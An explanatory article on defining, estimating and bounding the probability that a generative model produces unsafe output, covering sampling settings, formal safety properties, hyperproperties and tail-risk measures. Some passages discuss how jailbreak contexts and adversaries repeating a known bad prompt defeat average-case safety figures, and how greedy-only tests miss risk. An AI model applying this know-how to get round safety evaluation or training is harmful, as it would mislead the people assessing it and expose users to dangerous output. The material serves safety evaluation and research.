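# Risk as the probability of unsafe output: defining, estimating and bounding it in generative models

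## What does it mean for a model to assign probability to unsafe outputs?

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, images, code or other content in response to an input. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model often gives different answers to the same question because the software running it picks words partly at random. The model therefore has a probability distribution over all the answers it could give, and some of those may be dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon or a script for defrauding pensioners.

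Once we decide which answers count as unsafe, we can define risk for a given model and input as the sum of those answers' probabilities, which is the chance that the next answer will be unsafe. This chance is rarely zero, even for a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and testing each question only once can easily miss it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, under varying amounts of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers.

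### From tokens to whole outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "so long and thanks for", the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws one of the four words according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

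The context, *c*, is everything the model receives before it begins to answer. It includes the user's current query, any earlier conversation, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software silently places before the user's text. (Papers often call the context the "prompt" or "query".) System prompts can be long; according to Jurafsky and Martin, the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. If two people type the same question into two products built on the same model, the model may therefore receive quite different contexts.

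The probability of a complete output *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(y|c) = p(y₁|c) × p(y₂|c, y₁) × … × p(y_L|c, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

In the textbook example, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole process as a tree. The root is the context, each branch is a token with its probability, and each leaf is one complete output. The tree is enormous but finite, as *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) points out, because the vocabulary is finite and the output length is limited. The probabilities of all the leaves sum to one and make up the output distribution.

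### Temperature and truncation

The output distribution also depends on how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This tends to produce generic, repetitive text, so chatbots mostly sample instead. Pure sampling picks odd tokens fairly often because, although each one is very improbable, there are so many of them. In the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, pure sampling completes a sentence about Paris with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

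Most systems use something in between. The software divides every score by a number called the temperature, *T*, before applying the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so people often call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

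Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A removed token has probability exactly zero, and so does every output that requires that token at that step.

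### The unsafe set

Call the set of outputs that count as unsafe in a given context *U*. Membership can depend on the context, since a list of drug doses may be fine for a hospital pharmacist and alarming in a conversation about suicide. The unsafe probability is then

p(U|c) = Σ p(y|c), summed over every y in U.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) defines a model's risk on a fixed prompt as the total probability the model assigns to unsafe outputs. This quantity is exact, but the sum has far too many terms to compute in full.

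Nobody can list every output in U either, so in practice people use a judge, which is a rule that labels any output safe or unsafe. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. All of these make mistakes, and even a perfect judge would need someone to decide what counts as unsafe. For example, many recent models write out long reasoning before the final answer, so someone has to decide whether an output is unsafe when the reasoning contains a recipe for a poison but the answer is a refusal.

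Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, counted unsafe responses both with and without the model's reasoning. They gave about 1,600 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, an open model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe responses by 1.7 percentage points when only final answers counted, a difference that could be due to chance. When the reasoning counted too, the increase was 5.2 points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. For an open model, counting the reasoning seems more sensible because any user can read it.

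There is another way to write p(U|c), and most methods of estimation rest on it. Let h(y,c) be 1 if the output y is in U and 0 if it is not. The expected value of h, meaning its average over outputs weighted by their probabilities, is

E[h(y,c)] = Σ p(y|c) × h(y,c), summed over every possible y.

Every safe output contributes zero and every unsafe output contributes its own probability, so the sum is again p(U|c). The unsafe probability is therefore an average, and we can estimate it by sampling outputs, labeling each 0 if safe or 1 if unsafe, and taking the mean.

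h need not be 0 or 1. A judge could give a vague hint 0.25 and a complete set of instructions 1, and E[h(y,c)] would then be the expected harm per output. Kalai and colleagues note that their results hold for any bounded, non-negative score, but they use yes-or-no sets for simplicity. Most people who measure risk do the same, sometimes discarding detail they already have. For harmful requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The paper then counts any score of 0.75 or more as harmful. That cut-off is a judgement call, but a graded average is ambiguous, because an expected harm of 0.001 could mean one catastrophic answer in a thousand or one mildly bad answer in a hundred.

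Kalai and colleagues concede that a set of unsafe outputs cannot capture harm to society at large, or harm that builds up over many interactions when no single output is objectionable.

### A small example

Suppose someone sends a model a harmful request, and the first token is either "refuse", with probability 0.99, or "answer", with probability 0.01. After "refuse", the output stops safely with probability 0.999 and continues with probability 0.001. Half of these continuations are unsafe. After "answer", the output is unsafe with probability 0.2. Real models do produce refusals that turn unsafe. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, about robbing a bank, they found a response that opened with a warning about prison sentences and went on to describe robbers' common tactics "solely for educational purposes".

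The table gives the probability of each path. For temperatures other than 1, it treats every fork as a choice between two tokens.

| Path | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refuse", then stop | 0.999897 | 0.98901 | 0.8808 |
| "refuse", then safe continuation | 0.0000005 | 0.000495 | 0.0139 |
| "refuse", then unsafe continuation | 0.0000005 | 0.000495 | 0.0139 |
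| "answer", safe | 0.000096 | 0.008 | 0.0609 |
| "answer", unsafe | 0.000006 | 0.002 | 0.0304 |
| Total unsafe | 0.0000065 | 0.002495 | 0.0444 |

At temperature 1, p(U|c) = 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002495, or about one output in 400. About four-fifths of this probability comes from the "answer" branch, and the rest comes from outputs that begin with a refusal but become unsafe. Greedy decoding picks "refuse" and then stops, so a tester who looked only at the greedy output would record this model as safe.

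Temperature 0.5 squares the probability of each option at every fork, then rescales. The chance of "answer" drops from 0.01 to about 0.0001, and the unsafe share of what follows drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. The total unsafe probability is roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 400 times lower than before, with no change to the model itself. Truncation with a top-p threshold of 0.9 lowers it to exactly zero, because only "refuse" remains at the first step and only stopping remains at the second. Raising the threshold to 0.995 lets "answer" back in and brings the unsafe probability up to 0.002.

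Suppose the judge instead gives graded scores on the same tree, with 0.5 for unsafe continuations of refusals and 1 for unsafe direct answers. At temperature 1, the expected harm is then 0.0022475. The unsafe probability is 0.002 with a cut-off of 0.75, which excludes the unsafe continuations of refusals from U, and 0.002495 again with a cut-off of 0.5, which includes them.

Risk is also defined for a partial output, as the probability that it will end up unsafe. If the first token is "answer", this probability is 0.2; if it is "refuse", it is 0.0005. Weighting these values by the probabilities of the two tokens, 0.01 and 0.99, gives the original risk of 0.002495. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses this idea to stop dangerous outputs early. It estimates the probability that a partial response will end up unsafe, using the share of sampled completions that a judge labels unsafe.

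### Real models under different settings

In real models, temperature has a less regular effect. Latif and colleagues varied it for one version of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. On the benchmark SORRY-Bench, between 3.0% and 4.1% of responses were unsafe at every setting up to temperature 1.0, and 8.3% were unsafe at 1.3. The figure fell to 5.7% at 1.6, but a second judge found that no response at that setting fulfilled the request, which suggests that the model was producing gibberish rather than being more cautious.

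Other experiments found effects in different directions. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks generally succeeded more often as temperature, top-p and top-k increased, and that temperature had the largest effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-based models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1.0, the highest tested, and suspects that some of those outputs were too incoherent to comply.

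Another possible explanation is that lowering the temperature raises risk on some requests and reduces it on others. A low temperature favours whichever token is already most likely, and that token need not be the safe one. If "answer" started with probability 0.6, temperature 0.5 would raise it to 0.69. All these experiments report averages over many requests, so the increases and decreases could largely cancel out.

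Greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output in practice, although in theory it should. Latif and colleagues ran the same greedy test twice and got identical responses to only 63% of requests on one benchmark and 55% on the other. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other, a gap almost as wide as the whole spread they saw between temperatures 0 and 1. Larsen also saw verdicts change at temperature 0, and attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors, plus some inconsistency in the judge.

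p(U|c) therefore depends on the model, the context and the sampling settings, so a figure quoted without the settings is incomplete. Outside testers cannot always choose these settings. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k a developer sends. In that case, an outside tester can measure the risk only under the provider's settings.

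Greedy and sampled behaviour can differ greatly. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1.0, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful output. One harmful output in 10,000 was enough for a request to count, so the 74.0% is not the probability that a given output is harmful. It shows that p(U|c) was above zero for most of these requests, even though greedy decoding rarely produced a harmful output.

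The definition also covers outputs other than text. An image generator that starts from random noise and a description has a distribution over outputs too, and *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines its risk in the same way, as the probability that a fixed judge flags the image. Even very small probabilities matter for any widely used system, because people query language models billions of times a day. A million requests like the one in the small example would yield about 2,500 unsafe outputs at temperature 1, and six or seven at temperature 0.5.

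## How does a limit on probability differ from the rule that a bad event never happens?

Decades before chatbots existed, computer scientists had a definition of safety that didn't involve probabilities. An engineer specifies which behaviour is acceptable, and the program is safe if it can never do anything else. By that standard, the model in the small example is unsafe at all three temperatures in the table, even though the risk falls nearly 400-fold between temperature 1 and temperature 0.5.

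### Safety as a set of allowed runs

The definition comes from work on programs that run several processes at once, which can interfere with each other in ways that are hard to foresee. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) extended existing proof methods to such programs and introduced two kinds of requirement, safety and liveness. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

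Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally define safety and liveness properties. A run of a program is an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever). A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite stretch that cannot be continued into a run in P. Every violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can repair it.

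One of their examples is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must not be in their critical sections at the same time. (A critical section is code that only one process may run at once, for instance because it uses a shared printer.) If two processes break this rule at step 500, the first 500 steps are enough to show the violation. Guaranteed service, the rule that every request eventually gets a response, is a liveness property. No finite part of a run can show a violation of it, because a request that has waited an hour might still get its response. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

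For a language model, a run is a context followed by an output, one token per step, and event-based safety requires that no possible output belong to U. Nazeri and colleagues carry over the idea that a violation is permanent, which they compare to a robot hitting an obstacle. They require that if a text is in U, every longer text that begins with it is also in U. For example, if the first forty tokens are a working recipe for a poison, the output stays in U even if later tokens say the recipe was a joke.

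Judges that read complete outputs don't always behave this way. A response might open with a convincing scam email and then explain to pensioners how to spot it. "The output is never in U" is still a safety property, because outputs have a maximum length and any violation is visible by the last token, but we lose the chance to detect the violation early.

### Two models with the same possible outputs

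A limit on probability, p(U|c) ≤ ε, restricts how likely an unsafe output is rather than forbidding it outright. Suppose two models, Careful and Reckless, can respond in some context only with a refusal or with instructions for making nerve gas. Careful gives the instructions with probability 10⁻⁹ and Reckless with probability 0.5.

A run-by-run check passes a model if all the model's possible runs are in a set P of acceptable runs. Both models have the same two possible runs, refusing and giving out the instructions, but one gives out the instructions once in a billion requests and the other does so half the time. Both models pass if P contains both runs and fail otherwise, so no run-by-run check can separate them. The same is true of any two models with the same possible outputs.

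A tester who drew twenty outputs from each model could easily tell them apart, since Reckless would give the instructions about ten times. The tester would have to rely on that count, which is a property of the twenty runs together, because any single output could have come from either model.

Making the runs longer doesn't help either. Someone could treat a whole month of use as one run and require that at most 1% of its outputs be unsafe. This is still a requirement on each individual run, and Careful could produce a month of nothing but nerve gas instructions. Such a month is extremely improbable but possible, so Careful fails the requirement along with Reckless.

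### Where the limit fits in the theory

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement on individual runs (or "traces") of a program a trace property. An example is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. You can check it by looking in each run for a read followed by a network write. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs. Their example is a service agreement under which the mean response time must be at most one second. If the mean is taken within each run, this is a trace property, and a single run with a mean above one second violates it. If the mean is taken over all runs, whether a three-second response is acceptable depends on the response times in the other runs.

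The limit p(U|c) ≤ ε resembles the second version, but it also depends on how likely each run is. If runs record only the outputs, Careful and Reckless have the same set of runs, so even a hyperproperty can't separate them. The formula for mean response time has the same problem, since it averages a set of response times without weighting them by probability. For probabilistic systems, Clarkson and Schneider write the probabilities into the runs, so that each step includes its probability. The two models then have different sets of runs, and the limit is a hyperproperty.

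Removing possible outputs can increase risk. A model that loses some of its possible runs keeps every trace property it had, but Clarkson and Schneider show that hyperproperties can fail when runs are removed. Their example is a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the program always reveals the secret. Greedy decoding can have a similar effect on a model. If an unsafe answer is more likely than a refusal, greedy decoding removes the refusal and raises the probability of unsafe output to 1.

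Logicians have built languages for stating such requirements precisely enough that software can check them. One of these, linear temporal logic (LTL), covers trace properties. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, point out that LTL can express access control, which requires that nobody performs an operation without the right to, but can't express policies that relate one run to another. LTL also can't state probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) gives the example "99% of the executions answer each request eventually", which describes the executions as a whole.

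Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, can express this kind of statement. Its main operator, written P_I(Φ), means that the probability of a run satisfying Φ lies in the interval I. A limit on unsafe output becomes

P_[0,ε](the output is eventually unsafe),

evaluated at the point where the model has read the context and written nothing. As Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, notes, a PCTL formula is still simply true or false. A probability limit can therefore be just as strict a pass-or-fail rule as "never". In fact, for outputs of limited length, "never" is the special case ε = 0. (With infinite runs the two come apart. A fair coin could land heads forever, but the probability of that is zero.)

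PCTL evaluates one run at a time, which is enough to check a threshold but not to compare probabilities from different starting points. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) extends PCTL to make these comparisons, and illustrates why they are needed with a program that has a secret number *h* and a public output. One thread counts *h* down to zero and then sets the output to 2, while another thread sets the output to 1. A scheduler picks a thread at random at each step, and whichever thread writes last determines the result.

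If *h* is 0, the first thread needs only two steps, a test and a write. The output ends up as 1 only if the scheduler picks that thread twice in a row at the start, which has probability 1/4. If *h* is 5, the thread needs twelve steps and the probability is 1/4096. Both outputs are possible for every *h*, so no single run reveals the secret, but someone who watches many runs can estimate it. To rule this out, we have to compare the probability of each output across all values of the secret and check that it stays the same.

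The table sorts some possible requirements on a language model by what they involve.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| No output contains a banned phrase | Each run by itself |
| p(U\|c) ≤ 0.001 in one context | One probability threshold |
| p(U\|c) ≤ 0.001 in every context on a list | The same threshold, once per context |
| Unsafe probability averaged over a context distribution ≤ 0.001 | One threshold, with the choice of context added as the first random step |
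| Expected harm score ≤ 0.01 | One average over runs |
| Unsafe probability is the same whichever name the user gives | A comparison of probabilities |
| A new model is at most twice as risky as the old one | A comparison of probabilities |
| The same context always gets the same answer | A comparison of pairs of runs, without probabilities |

Most of the limits people want on unsafe output are in the first five rows and need no comparison between runs.

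*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) introduces a logic that can express nearly all of these requirements in one notation. Older logics for hyperproperties use "for every run" and "for some run". This one uses a minimum, a maximum and an average over runs, so the limit on unsafe output is a threshold on the average of the 0-or-1 labels. Averages are also easier to test, because the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance when a formula is built only from averages. Maximums and minimums have no such fixed number, and estimating them takes extra assumptions about how extreme values behave.

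"Quantitative hyperproperty" has an earlier meaning that would be misleading here. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah, 2019) uses it for a limit on the number of runs that stand in some relation, such as the number of different outputs an observer could see for the same public input. This is useful for measuring how much a password checker leaks, but a count of unsafe outputs is a poor guide to risk. Careful and Reckless have one unsafe output each, despite their different risks, and a model with a million unsafe outputs whose probabilities total 10⁻⁹ is far safer than Reckless.

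### Why "never" is usually false

The example of Careful and Reckless is close to the normal case for language models. Powers of *e* are always positive, so softmax gives every token some probability at every step. Without truncation, a model can therefore output any text that its vocabulary can spell and that fits within the length limit, whatever the context. A model asked for the capital of France could reply with a recipe for nerve gas. If the recipe were fifty tokens long and each token had probability one in a million, the whole recipe would have probability 10⁻³⁰⁰.

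Any two models with the same vocabulary and length limit therefore have the same possible outputs when they sample this way. Safety training can change the probabilities enormously but can't remove any output. The small exception is that computers round extremely small numbers to zero. In the common 32-bit format, this happens to a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score. Rounding is no basis for a safety guarantee, because nobody chose which tokens it would remove. Nazeri and colleagues say only that the probability of harm is "rarely exactly zero".

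Developers can restore the guarantee that some sets of outputs never occur by changing the software around the model. Truncation removes unlikely outputs whether or not they are safe, so an unsafe answer that is likely in some context remains possible. Proving that nothing unsafe gets through would require examining every remaining continuation in every context.

Constrained decoding is more deliberate. Before each token, the software sets to zero the probability of any token that would break a rule, then rescales the rest. If the rule is that the output must not contain a certain phrase, the proof is short. The empty output doesn't contain the phrase, and no step can complete it, so no output ever contains it. This is an invariance argument, the method that Alpern and Schneider associate with safety properties: show that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. (The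 rule has to look at the text and not just at individual tokens, because the same phrase can often be split into tokens in several ways.)

The guarantee covers only what the rule specifies. Software can ensure that an output never contains the name of a poison, but the model could still describe the poison in other words, and may become more likely to do so. Suppose that at some point in an unsafe answer the name has probability 0.9, a synonym 0.05 and a change of subject 0.05. After the software removes the name and rescales the remaining probabilities, the synonym has probability 0.5. The probability of an unsafe answer has dropped only from 0.95 to 0.5, even though the name can no longer appear.

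A filter on complete outputs works in a similar way. The judge checks each output before the user sees it, and the software replaces anything flagged with a refusal. If the filter always runs and always gives the same verdict on the same text, no flagged output reaches a user, though outputs that the judge wrongly passes still do. The filter also has to finish before the user sees any text. Many chatbots display words as they produce them, and a dangerous recipe can't be taken back once someone has read it. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues doesn't need to recognise unsafe outputs, but it only limits their probability.

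Hard rules work best when U consists of actions that a program can identify. For example, if a model works as an agent, meaning that it can run commands on a computer, the rule against writing to the network after reading a file is easy to enforce. The software records whether the agent has read a file and, once it has, blocks every later network write, regardless of how likely the model was to attempt one.

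### What one bad output proves

A single unsafe output disproves the rule that a bad event never happens, however it was found. Whether it is evidence against a limit on probability, such as one in a million, depends on how many outputs the tester drew. If the true probability is exactly one in a million, a tester who draws a million outputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one unsafe output, so finding one is no reason to doubt the limit. A tester who draws only a thousand has about a one in a thousand chance, so if they find one, the limit looks doubtful. A screenshot of an unsafe output on social media disproves the rule but is very weak evidence against the limit, because someone usually picked it out of an unknown number of conversations.

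A test that finds no unsafe outputs supports a limit on their probability, and the more samples it includes, the lower the limit it can support. But no number of samples can prove that a model using plain softmax sampling will never produce an unsafe output, because an output with probability 10⁻¹² would almost certainly not appear in any practical test. A proof has to come from how the software works, as with constrained decoding.

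A tester who can read the model's token probabilities has another way to refute a probability limit, which doesn't depend on luck. A single unsafe output with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶ proves that p(U|c) exceeds one in a million, even if the model has never produced that output. The tester can also add up the probabilities of several unsafe outputs until the total exceeds ε.

When each run is recorded with its probability, the limit p(U|c) ≤ ε behaves like a safety property of the whole distribution. A finite list of unsafe outputs can then violate the limit permanently, because further outputs don't lower the probability of those already listed. Clarkson and Schneider, by contrast, class mean response time as a form of liveness, along with the requirement that a system refresh its secrets on time with high probability. They reason that no finite set of observations can show that the mean response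 time is too high, because enough fast responses could always bring it back down.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers are used to bad events that are possible but very improbable. An attacker who guesses at random could find the right key on the first try, whether the key is a four-digit PIN or a random string of 128 bits. A check that considers each possible run separately would treat the two alike, because both allow a run in which the guess is right. A limit on probability can rule out the PIN and allow the string, because the chance of a correct first guess is one in 10,000 for the PIN and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for the string.

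Cryptographic security covers every adversary with a limited amount of computing time, while the usual claims about chatbots cover only the average user and are much weaker. A typical cryptographic definition describes a game, such as working out which of two messages has been encrypted, and requires that every such adversary do hardly any better than chance. Ahmadian and Torfah measure the success of a password attack by averaging each guess's success over users and then taking the maximum over guesses. If 1% of users choose "123456", an attacker who picks at random from a million possible passwords succeeds one time in a million, but the best guess succeeds one time in a hundred.

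Suppose a model receives a million different contexts equally often. One of them is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, and it produces unsafe output with probability 0.5. For the others, the probability is practically zero. The average is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below one in a million. That average describes ordinary use, but an attacker who knows the jailbreak succeeds about half the time.

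The average can also change without any change to the model. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, observe that engineers normally guarantee that a system works provided its environment meets certain assumptions, but that in security the environment "actively seeks to invalidate" them. How often each context occurs is one such assumption. Once somebody posts the jailbreak on a forum, it will appear in more than one context in a million.

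Cryptographic guarantees would be useful but are hard to apply to chatbots. Cryptographers often support a bound by showing that any successful attack would also solve a problem they believe to be very hard, such as factoring large numbers. Nobody has shown that finding a jailbreak is hard in this sense. Requiring a bound to hold against every adversary is also very demanding when the adversary writes the context. A user could paste in a recipe for a poison and ask for a translation, so someone has to decide whether repeating what the user already has counts as unsafe.

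### When one catastrophe is enough

Some outputs are so dangerous that even one is unacceptable. If a model gives one person instructions for starting a pandemic, its refusals to a billion others don't make up for the harm. On this view, setting any ε above zero amounts to permitting a disaster, and the only acceptable rule is that such an output never occurs.

When no model can meet the rule that a bad event never happens, the rule doesn't help in choosing between models. Careful and Reckless both fail it, so it gives no reason to replace one with the other, and a model made a thousand times safer can still fail. Switching the model off would satisfy the rule, as would returning the same refusal to every input. Proofs that a bad event never happens also rest on assumptions. Pavlovic and Seidel recall security protocols that experts had analysed for years and that turned out to be insecure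 once they were in use. In most cases the proofs were logically sound, but the attacks relied on something that the mathematical model had left out.

A better response is to choose ε according to how bad the output is and how often people will use the model. The chance of at least one unsafe output in N uses is at most N times the largest unsafe probability in any single use. Suppose a company expects a billion requests like the one in the example, and will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model ever gives out the nerve gas instructions. Then ε should be 10⁻³ divided by 10⁹, or 10⁻¹². Careful's probability of 10⁻⁹ is a thousand times this limit, and over a billion independent requests it would have a 63% chance of giving out the instructions at least once. The same company might accept a limit of one in a thousand for rude replies, so U should be divided by severity, with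 a separate limit for each part.

The objection is still partly right, because drawing outputs one by one can't realistically confirm a limit of 10⁻¹². For the worst outcomes, a hard rule is safer wherever software can enforce one. A company can stop an agent from sending money without a person's approval, because software can recognise a payment. Software can't reliably recognise dangerous medical advice, so the company has to accept a small ε there.

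## Which single number should stand for the risk: an average, a worst case or a tail?

The unsafe probability p(U|c) describes a model in one context. A widely used chatbot runs in millions of contexts, and p(U|c) may be one in a billion in some of them and one in two in others. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would like one number that summarizes the risk across all of them. Several such numbers exist, and they can rank two models in opposite orders.

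Most of these measures depend on a context distribution, D, which gives the probability of each context reaching the model. D might describe real conversations or a set of test questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines several of the measures below. In one of its examples, a model receives many different requests for instructions for making chlorine gas, and its developer wants to know whether any of them will succeed. In the table, p₁ to p_n are the unsafe probabilities of *n* contexts from D, and τ is a threshold that the tester chooses.

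| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean unsafe probability | E[p(U\|c)], the average over contexts from D |
| Supremum | The largest p(U\|c) over all possible contexts |
| Upper quantile, Q(n) | The value that p(U\|c) reaches or exceeds in a share 1/n of contexts |
| Worst-context risk | max(p₁, …, p_n) |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of contexts with p(U\|c) > τ |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n) |
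| Expected graded harm | E[h(y,c)], the average harm score over contexts and outputs |

Q(*n*) is the unsafe probability that a fraction 1/*n* of contexts reach or exceed, so Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. Jones and colleagues use Q(*n*) to forecast the worst-context risk among *n* contexts. It is a typical value for that risk, not an upper bound, because when *n* is large there is about a 63% chance that at least one of *n* random contexts reaches or exceeds it. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of contexts whose unsafe probability reaches a chosen threshold, so if Q(1,000) is 0.1, about one context in a thousand has an unsafe probability of 0.1 or more. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unsafe output when the model answers each of the *n* contexts once.

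### Two models with the same average

Suppose Model A has a 0.0001 probability of unsafe output in every context, while Model B has a probability of 0.1 in one context in a thousand and 0 in all the others. Both have a mean probability of 0.0001.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean unsafe probability | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Aggregate risk over 10,000 fresh contexts | 63% | 63% |
| 99th percentile | 0.0001 | 0 |
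| 99.95th percentile | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Supremum | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 0.00001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of success in 100 tries at the worst context | 1% | 99.997% |

The two models' aggregate risks are equal only on average. Over 1,000 fresh contexts, Model A's aggregate risk is always 9.5%. Model B's depends on how many of those contexts are bad. There is a 37% chance that none are, which makes the risk zero. With one bad context it is 10%, with two it is 19%, and the average over all the possibilities is again 9.5%.

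The two models differ sharply in the last row. Someone who knows one of Model B's bad contexts and sends it 100 times has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 3 in 100,000, of getting no unsafe output. Against Model A, the same person has about a 1% chance of getting at least one unsafe output in 100 attempts.

This only works for someone who knows a bad context. A person who picks a context at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe output from Model A but only a 0.1% chance from Model B, where the context is almost certainly a safe one. Model B is therefore safer until somebody finds a bad context and shares it. It may also be easier to repair, since a developer who can identify the bad contexts can remove all the risk by blocking them, whereas Model A has no particular context to block.

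The mean does limit how concentrated the risk can be. If the mean is 0.0001, at most one context in a thousand can have an unsafe probability of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would raise the mean above 0.0001 (Markov's inequality). Model B is exactly at that limit. The same mean would also allow every output to be unsafe in one context in 10,000.

People use "tail risk" for both models' problems, which is confusing. Angell and colleagues use it to mean unlikely outputs within one context, and Model A has that risk in every context. Model B's tail risk comes from rare contexts, where unsafe output isn't especially rare. A tester who draws 10,000 outputs from one ordinary context has a 63% chance of seeing an unsafe output from Model A and no chance of seeing one from Model B.

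### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Banks have a similar problem when they summarise the losses an investment might make, and two of their measures now turn up in work on language models. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain both as answers to simple questions about the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss among those cases. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which they call expected shortfall, is the average loss among them. If α is the share of cases left out, so that α = 0.95 for the worst 5%, then

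CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with *u* running from α to 1.

(Some papers use α for the worst share itself.) There is an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise, which comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over *s* of { s + E[max(X − s, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

VaR ignores how bad the losses beyond the threshold are. It can also be zero for two risks separately but positive for the two together. Suppose two chatbots each give an unsafe answer in 4% of conversations, independently of each other. At level 0.95, VaR is zero for each. But someone who has one conversation with each has a 7.8% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, so VaR for the pair is one unsafe answer. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure for this reason. CVaR avoids this problem. It is 0.8 for each chatbot and about 1.03 for the pair,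 which is less than the sum of 1.6.

VaR can also jump when α changes slightly, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. For example, Model B's unsafe probability is 0 at the 99.8th percentile and 0.1 at the 99.95th.

If outputs are simply safe or unsafe, however, CVaR tells us almost nothing new. Give each unsafe output a loss of 1 and each safe output a loss of 0, and suppose p is smaller than 1 − α. The worst outputs, with total probability 1 − α, then include all the unsafe ones, and safe outputs make up the rest. The average loss among them is

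CVaR_α = p/(1 − α).

The minimum formula gives the same answer. For *s* between 0 and 1, the expression is s + p(1 − s)/(1 − α), a straight line that rises with *s* when p < 1 − α, so the minimum is p/(1 − α), at s = 0. In the small example, p was 0.002495 at temperature 1, so CVaR is 20p = 0.0499 at level 0.95 and 100p = 0.2495 at level 0.99. Once p reaches 1 − α, CVaR stays at 1.

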